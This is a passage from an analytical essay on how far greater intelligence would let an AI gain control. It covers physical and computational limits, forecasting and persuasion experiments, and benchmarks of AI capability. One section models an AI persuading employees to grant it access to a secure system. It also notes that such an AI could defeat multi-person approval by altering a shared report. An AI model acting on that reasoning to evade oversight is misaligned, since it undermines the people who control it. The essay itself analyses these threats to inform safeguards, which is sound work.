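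Chess gives better evidence about large leads, since engines are far stronger than any person. It shows that a large enough lead can overcome a serious shortage of resources, at least against opponents who make mistakes. But there can be a limit to the shortage a lead can overcome. An engine with only its king can't checkmate anyone, so a large enough material advantage, which an ordinary set of pieces can provide, protects even a beginner from losing to an opponent of any intelligence. Outside chess, an agent may be able to acquire new resources or invent something that makes its opponent's resources useless, so we can't assume that a similar limit exists.

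## Limits on what greater intelligence can achieve

Many tasks outside chess also have a limit on performance that no agent can exceed, however intelligent. A superintelligence can far outperform people only at tasks where the best human performance is well below that limit. The premise that much higher intelligence would achieve more therefore depends on how far the best people are from the limit in the tasks that give an agent control.

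Grace lists three kinds of task that seem to have little headroom:

- People already come close to the best possible performance, as in solving a Rubik's cube reliably.
- People already get most of the value. Designers still improve forks slightly, but a handle with prongs on the end provides nearly all of what anyone wants from a fork.
- Better performance quickly becomes intractable, as in forecasting the weather months ahead.

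She expects a lot of headroom in four other kinds:

- Competitive tasks, where what matters is being better than an opponent.
- Tasks that are worth twice as much when done twice as fast, if thinking is what takes the time.
- Tasks where theory suggests that the best possible performance is far beyond anything yet seen.
- Tasks that people do by very inefficient methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so one could have predicted before calculators existed that a machine would beat them at arithmetic. Grace suspects that she thinks about macroeconomics with intuitions meant for water.

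A task can therefore lack headroom because it is too easy or because it is too hard. Heating a house with a gas boiler is an example of the easy kind. If a boiler turns 90% of its fuel's energy into heat for the house, a perfect boiler would deliver only 11% more, and no engineer, however clever, could improve on that.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

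A more intelligent weather forecaster can get more out of the same measurements, but she can't recover information that nobody measured. Suppose the error in her forecast doubles every day and a half. After 15 days it has doubled ten times and is about a thousand times its original size. Instruments a thousand times as precise would therefore extend the forecast by only another 15 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be even smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

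Some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. An agent can also exploit a chaotic system instead of predicting it far ahead. The path of a small object pulled by the Earth, Moon and Sun can be chaotic, so a slight push at the right moment can change its later course enormously. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used this to send ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel left, past the Moon five times and on to a comet, which it reached in 1985. They had to keep tracking the spacecraft and correcting its path, and an agent that can't keep measuring and acting soon loses this advantage.

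### Hard computations and fast computers

Some questions have a definite answer that takes too long to compute. A common form of encryption, AES-256, has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the right key much faster than trying keys one by one, although nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so a defender can make the attacker's search far longer with very little extra computation.

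Faster computers can help only up to a point, because physics limits how fast a computer can run. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a system with energy *E* can perform at most 4*E*/*h* operations per second, where *h* is Planck's constant. One kilogram of matter has an energy of *mc*², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach that speed, it would have to turn all its mass into energy, and Lloyd compares its condition to a thermonuclear explosion.

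A modern AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 35 orders of magnitude below the physical limit, so forecasts for this century can ignore that limit. But a problem whose difficulty grows exponentially can be too hard for any computer that physics allows. Even if Lloyd's computer could test one key per operation, it would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try every AES-256 key, which is roughly 500 million times the age of the universe.

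Often, though, an agent doesn't need the exact answer. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is a hard problem, but good software finds routes within a few per cent of the shortest. A delivery firm that uses such software could shorten its routes by only those few per cent even with a perfect method, so the headroom here is small.

### Opponents who adapt

A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random, with equal probability, will break even on average against anyone. A superintelligence that couldn't predict or influence the random choices would do no better than a child. It could do much better against a player who picks by instinct, because people have habits. How much greater intelligence can help therefore depends on how the opponent plays, and even a dull opponent can remove the advantage by rolling a die to choose each move.

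In most contests neither side has such a perfect defence, and the better player usually wins. But Grace points out that when both sides improve, nobody ends up better off than before. She imagines much better advertisements aimed at consumers who have become much better at resisting them, and brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defenders. In these cases it matters a great deal whether only one side has superior intelligence.

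Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, illustrate the problem. Hindustan Times reports that a developer of Preseen, an AI forecasting system, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, a 55,000-fold gain. Growing his money by the same factor again would give him about $108 billion, which other traders would have to lose. Long before that, they would stop betting against him or start using similar systems. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI forecasters to dominate these markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If they do, each will have fewer mistakes to profit from.

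### Waiting for experiments

Thinking is only part of most research. According to Luuk, making a new molecule in drug discovery takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012, after they had built a large enough accelerator.

Experiments can also be slow because mistakes are harmful. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because a car that is still learning can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, such as tests of drugs or economic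 policies.

More intelligence would speed up some fields much more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects progress to accelerate most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics. Even with slow experiments in some fields, it predicts that advanced AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade.

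Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a general account of these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots helps very little. Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way: how much does a little more intelligence add, given everything else that a task requires? He named five things that could hold back a very intelligent agent:

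- the speed of the outside world, including cells, machines and people
- missing data
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems, such as chaotic ones
- human constraints, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits
- physical laws

Amodei also expected intelligence to find ways around many of the other constraints in the long run, though never all of them. A biologist today may have to wait weeks for an animal experiment, but over several years she might develop a method that gives the answer in a dish. He forecast that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. This roughly tenfold acceleration is extraordinary by historical standards, but far slower than if progress depended only on intelligence.

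### Luuk's bound on the speed of discovery

Luuk, whose formula multiplies intelligence by knowledge and access, has also tried to calculate how much intelligence can speed up discovery when every idea needs a test. In his model, an agent chooses from a pool of hypotheses. A share *r* of them are productive, meaning that a test would confirm them and improve what the agent can do. An agent with skill *b* picks the best productive hypothesis with probability *b*, and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive one is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. Every test takes the same time, so an agent with skill *b*₁ makes progress faster than one with skill *b*₂ by a factor of

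M = [*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*] / [*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*].

If a superintelligent agent has a skill of 0.9 and a regular one has a skill of 0.1, M depends on *r*, the fraction of hypotheses that are productive. When *r* = 0.5, the regular agent often succeeds by luck, and M is only about 1.7. M rises to about 4.8 at *r* = 0.1 and about 8.3 at *r* = 0.01. As *r* approaches 0, luck stops helping either agent and M approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9.

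Luuk then simulated agents searching through 100 real hypotheses mixed with 900 useless ones. The agents could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital domain and 100 in the physical domain. In half of these scenarios, Luuk added authorisation delays to ten hypotheses that many others depended on. Testing one of these ten took 20 times as long as usual in the digital domain and five times as long in the physical domain. The table shows the average time agents took to find every improvement they could.

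| Domain | Regular agent (0.1) | Superintelligent agent (0.9) | Perfect chooser (1.0) | Superintelligent agent's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

The superintelligent agent has about the same relative advantage in both domains, but it takes almost 100 times as long in the physical one because even an agent that never chooses badly has to wait for its tests. In an easier pair of scenarios, where the agents start with most of the knowledge they need, the superintelligent agent takes about 12 units of time when no hypotheses are useless and 13 when three-quarters are. The regular agent's time rises from 22 to 98. Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who predicts a very rapid takeover, because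 superior intelligence brings a large advantage only where a search is difficult, and difficult searches in the physical world usually require slow tests. Luuk accepts that a digital search can be both difficult and fast.

He also concludes that authorisation delays hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital domain, they make the superintelligent agent's search 4.9 times as long and the regular agent's only 1.6 times as long. But they add less time to the superintelligent agent's search, about 41 units compared with 56 for the regular agent. The ratio is higher for the superintelligent agent mainly because its search was so short to begin with, and it still finishes well ahead. Such delays give people more time to notice what an agent is doing, but they don't help a slower competitor catch up.

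#### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of 9 depends on the numbers Luuk chose. Skill can't exceed 1 by definition, so no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with a skill of 0.1. Luuk also simulated a "naive" agent with a skill of 0.009. Compared with that agent, the superintelligent one has a ceiling of 100, and its speed-up in the physical domain was about 55. Nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale, so we can't use the formula to calculate how much faster than them a superintelligence would be.

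The model also fixes the list of hypotheses. A more intelligent agent works through the list in a better order but can't add to it. All the agents therefore end up with about the same capabilities, and intelligence affects only how soon they get them. This assumes away the possibility that matters most for the claim about control, which is that a superintelligence might discover something people never would.

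The model also fixes the time each test takes. Agents can't design a better test or replace one with a simulation. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulations don't capture this. He replies that a new method is itself a hypothesis and needs testing. That is true, but an agent has to test the method only once. Suppose a perfect chooser needs ten tests that take 100 units of time each, or 1,000 in total. If it instead spends 300 units building and checking a simulation that can replace each test and takes 1 unit per run, it finishes in 310.

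Determining a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold can predict many structures in minutes, often accurately enough to replace the experiment, but only because its developers trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out over several decades.

Agents in the model also test one hypothesis at a time, while real laboratories run many tests at once. If ten necessary discoveries come in three stages, and the discoveries within a stage don't depend on each other, an agent with enough equipment could finish in 300 units instead of 1,000. It would still have to finish each stage before starting the next. A trial that checks whether a drug causes cancer within ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. Luuk is therefore right that tests can limit the speed of discovery,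 but his figures don't establish where that limit is.

### Are people near the limit at forecasting and persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, and they argue that people have little room for improvement at some important ones. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think teams of humans should be especially hard to beat, particularly with simple automated tools. They admit that it's unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration or limited patience.

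Their main reason is "irreducible error", the error that no forecaster can avoid because the outcome is partly random. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, on all the available evidence, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A good forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22, which is only 0.01 worse.

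#### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent under 150 hours on it and about $2,000 on computing and data. The questions covered many topics, including the price of oil, a hantavirus outbreak and whether governments would restrict data centres.

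This doesn't meet the exact terms of the prediction. Only some of the Cup's questions are geopolitical, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and they didn't compete as a team. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head contests.

Earlier in 2026, Metaculus, the platform that runs the Cup, combined the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one team and those of ten leading AI systems into another, and compared the teams on 99 questions about events up to May. The AI team scored −1.25 against the humans, where 0 would be a tie. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the humans' narrow win could easily be due to chance. Individually, nine of the ten professionals did better than every AI system. In the previous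 such contest, in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20.03.

The prediction about forecasting still holds as worded, but the results leave the main reason given for it in doubt. Whether or not people were already close to the limit, we would expect AI systems to catch up with them, but we would expect further improvement only if they weren't. A near-tie in 2026 fits both possibilities, and only later contests can distinguish them.

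The idea of irreducible error also has a problem, because the size of the error depends on what the forecaster knows. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes how Preseen's system answered a question about an Ethiopian election by reading results in Amharic from official documents. This removed some of the uncertainty that a forecaster who couldn't read them would have faced. An AI that reads far more than any team of people can might therefore lower the minimum error, at least where useful information exists that nobody has had time to find.

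To control events, an agent must also be able to predict what would happen *if* it took a certain action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. Being good at predicting elections is therefore weak evidence of being good at influencing them.

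#### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect against people who had chatted about something non-political.

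| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, were paid to prepare, for an average of eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave 43 of them about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. After the coaching, the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

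The fourth experiment measured how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

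These results don't meet the exact terms of the prediction either. Changing one's opinion of a policy isn't an action against one's interest. Giving away part of £1 is an action, but it costs little, and many donors are glad to give. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised a similar objection to an earlier study in which participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity, twenty times the sum in the new experiment. They argued that people often donate voluntarily, so such a test provides little evidence about whether AI could persuade them to do something dangerous.

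A better test would offer participants a choice between £20 in cash and a lottery ticket worth £5 on average. An AI and a group of experienced salespeople would each try to persuade them to take the ticket, and the researchers would refund any losses afterwards. If many more people took the ticket after talking to the AI than after talking to the salespeople, the result would count against the prediction.

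The experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. World-champion debaters are about as well trained at argument as people get, yet the AI was clearly more persuasive in text conversations. Speed also mattered, although Narayanan and Kapoor consider it irrelevant to most tasks. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from making more factual claims in the same conversation, not from understanding the listener better.

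The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who responded, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An agent that wanted lasting influence would have to keep talking to people who were still willing to listen.

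### A limit on one task and a limit on control

None of these limits alone shows how much control an intelligent agent could gain, because an agent can often choose another task. For example, no gas boiler can deliver more heat than its fuel contains. But a power station might turn half of the same gas's energy into electricity, and a heat pump can use that electricity to deliver about three times as much heat to the house by drawing heat from the air outside. The house then receives about 1.5 times the energy in the fuel, without breaking the limit on boilers, because a heat pump warms the house in a different way.

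Other limits have similar ways around them. An agent that can't predict next month's weather can build a strong roof. One that can't break a cipher can trick someone into revealing the key, and one that can't win at rock, paper, scissors can decline to play. So listing tasks at which a superintelligence would do no better than people doesn't refute the claim about control.

But sometimes every way of reaching a goal faces the same obstacle. A person who wants to sell a new drug legally has to get it approved, no matter how she discovered it. Opponents can also create such obstacles, for example by requiring physical keys and approval from several people, as Luuk recommends.

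An obstacle can be much harder to overcome when there is no way around it. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any given employee to help it gain access to a secure system, and each employee decides independently. If any one of ten employees can grant access, the AI succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If three particular employees must all agree, the probability is 0.3³, or about 3%. To reach 97% in that case, the AI would need about a 99% chance of persuading each of them.

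Luuk argues that rules of the second kind protect an institution even against an AI that is very good at manipulating people. The calculation supports him only if the three employees decide independently. If they all rely on the same report, an AI that can alter the report needs to deceive them only once.

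## Measuring AI systems that pass the human range

Researchers usually test an AI system with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and report the share it gets right. This works well as long as every system fails some of the tasks. Once a system solves them all, its score can't rise, even if it could solve much harder tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took about 14 months. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

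Two systems can both get a perfect score even if one is much more reliable. Suppose one has a 99% chance of solving any problem of this kind and the other has a 99.99% chance. The second fails a hundred times less often, but the first still has a 65% chance of solving all 43 problems, so the two will usually tie. A perfect score on 43 problems is consistent with any failure rate from zero to about 7%, and it doesn't show how a system would do on harder problems.

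Errors in the answer key can lower the ceiling further, since even a perfect mathematician loses marks wherever the key is wrong. When Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Such errors are a growing difficulty for tests above the human level, because the examiners may not know the right answers themselves. Mathematics is one of the easier fields to mark, since people can often check a proof that they couldn't have found.

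### A ceiling at the well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results, using psychologists' tests adapted to AI systems. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and the maximum score of 100% means AGI.

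| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, understanding and composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned method | 0% | 7% |
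| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0% | 6% |
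| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two totals on their project page.

GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, where the syllabus ends at calculus, so GPT-6 Astra could score no higher even though it solves research problems. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this ceiling on purpose, because they wanted to measure human-level AI and not a system with the combined skills of all educated people. Their score is useful for finding gaps, such as GPT-5's complete failure to store new long-term memories, but it can't measure how far a system is above the human level.

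An extra percentage point means the system has covered a bit more of the human range. GPT-5's total is slightly more than twice GPT-4's, but this doesn't make GPT-5 twice as capable, because the ratio depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. On the first three abilities alone, GPT-5 has only 1.6 times as many points. On vision and hearing, GPT-4 has no points, so the ratio is undefined.

### Elo ratings

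One way to avoid a fixed top score is to make systems compete with each other. Each new champion can then earn a higher rating by beating the last one. The Elo formula used in chess predicts results from the gap between two ratings, and it also works backwards. If a player's expected score per game is *p*, its lead in rating points is

d = 400 × log₁₀[p / (1 − p)].

A player who scores 75% is about 191 points ahead, and one who scores 99.9% is about 1,200 ahead.

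An extra Elo point raises a player's odds of winning by about 0.6% against any opponent. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on scales for AI progress, explains that "twice as strong" has one exact meaning in Elo, which is that a player's odds of winning double against every opponent. That takes a gain of about 120 points. Doubling the rating itself means nothing, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

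Very large leads are hard to measure directly. If one engine wins every game against another, the formula gives an infinite lead. Testers can estimate a finite one by using players of intermediate strength. If engine A has odds of 10 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 10 to 1 against C, the formula predicts odds of 100 to 1 for A against C, though the actual games might go differently.

A game can have a highest possible level of play even though its rating scale has no maximum. The best chess engines make so few mistakes that they nearly always draw from the usual starting position, so games in engine tournaments start from positions that favour one side.

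Outside games, winning a comparison is often a poor measure of ability. If one student scores 100 out of 100 on every exam and another always scores 99, the first wins every time and her Elo lead is infinite, although they know almost the same amount. The same essay makes this point about programming, where a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1 but isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

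### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses nearly the same mathematics, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Hardly any model has taken all of them, so Epoch works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

- *C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI value.
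- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together by finding the values that best fit the scores.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

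Epoch sets the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 it scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. Another model has probably passed that level since, because by early December the weekly newsletter *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) multiplies a model's odds of success by e^α, where α depends on the benchmark. This raises the odds by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. Doubling an ECI value has no meaning, because Epoch chose the zero point and the size of the unit. GPT-5, for example, had a value of 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale.

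Differences between values are more useful than ratios, but they depend on the formula's S-shaped curve, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that other curves can fit the scores just as well and would give different distances, though it accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend. The paper's more serious objection is that people choose new benchmarks with current models in mind. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may be due to the tests.

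The same worry applies to claims about how fast AI is improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, after an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This comparison requires a point to mean the same thing before and after October 2025, though it doesn't require a true zero because it compares two rates of change.

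The index has no maximum value, but it can't measure a system that has saturated all the benchmarks. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores fall between 10% and 90%, and it treats a perfect score as 99.9%. If a system solved every benchmark, Epoch would need harder ones to give it a value.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures models in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this works. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For the majority of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. It runs the AI model six times on each task, then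 fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *t* is the task's length for a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is one half), and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

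The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the model is usually several times faster. The model has an even chance of success across tasks of that length overall, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

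#### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR can locate the point where a model's success rate falls to 50% only if the model fails enough of the long tasks. If a model solved every task up to 16 hours long, the results would look much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

This problem was already serious in February 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In May METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

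Other test suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra solved so many that the estimate of its time horizon on this suite ranged widely, from eight minutes to an hour.

Failures on short tasks can distort a model's measured horizon. If METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, the model's horizon would *fall* by about 25%, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The formula uses one slope for tasks of every length, so removing the short-task failures makes the best-fitting curve steeper, and it crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

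In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

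#### What a doubling means

If a model's horizon doubles, it can complete tasks twice as long with the same reliability. Time has a true zero, so "twice the horizon" is meaningful, but it is much less clear whether it also means "twice as capable."

Few people would say that the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. But it would have if capability were proportional to the time horizon, which rose from 293 minutes to 719. Doubling the horizon also doesn't always take the same amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, for AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going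 from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if METR's professionals were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. We can therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon, unless METR used stronger professionals for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

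Human time also stops working as a unit when people can't do the task. An average physicist in 1915 might not have discovered general relativity in any finite amount of time, so a machine that could do it would have no measurable horizon. METR's scale has no upper limit in principle, but in practice it only covers tasks that can be assigned a human completion time.

#### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

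METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, but much real work has neither property. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where Naam adjusted the figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's tasks and the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long.

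Part of the gap is due to whose time is measured. An expert who already knows a project may finish a task ten times as fast as METR's professionals, who come to it with little background. If this accounts for a factor of ten, messier tasks could explain the remaining factor of three or four. The benchmark figure and the company figure would then both be right, but for different kinds of work.

### Rating the demands of each task

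*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) describes what tasks require using 18 scales, which cover demands such as reasoning, specialist knowledge and volume of work. Each scale runs from 0 to an open-ended top level of "5+", with a written description of every level. A language model rates each task against these descriptions. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

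This gives a profile instead of a single number. A system might reach level 4 in mathematical reasoning but only level 2 in judging what other people think. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 kinds of task and used the demand levels to predict which individual questions each model would get right, including questions from benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen.

The scales remain usable after a system reaches the top score on one benchmark, because testers can add more demanding tasks. But somebody has to write those tasks and rate them correctly, which becomes harder as the tasks move beyond what people can do. Gaining a level means that the system can meet the next description on the scale. The step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and level 4 doesn't mean twice the ability of level 2.

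### How much more capable is GPT-6 Astra than GPT-5?

The answer depends heavily on the scale. The expected scores below come from the ECI formula and aren't test results. The last row uses a rule of thumb, reported by Naam, that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra relative to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI value | 150 | 167 | 1.1 times |
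| Expected score on WeirdML | 59% | 85% | 1.4 times |
| Expected score on ARC-AGI | 72% | 99% | 1.4 times |
| Odds of success on ARC-AGI | 2.6 to 1 | 93 to 1 | 36 times |
| Projected 80% time horizon | | | 11 times |

All five rows describe the same 17-point difference, so choosing a different row doesn't add evidence that progress is fast or slow. The choice of scale also explains why the ECI can rise in a fairly straight line while time horizons grow exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability would look explosive when measured in hours. But employers pay for hours, so time is arguably what matters economically. Both views fit the data. The definitions of superintelligence that use percentiles or multiples of a human gap replace this choice with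 their own choice of units.

### Why none of these scales measures control

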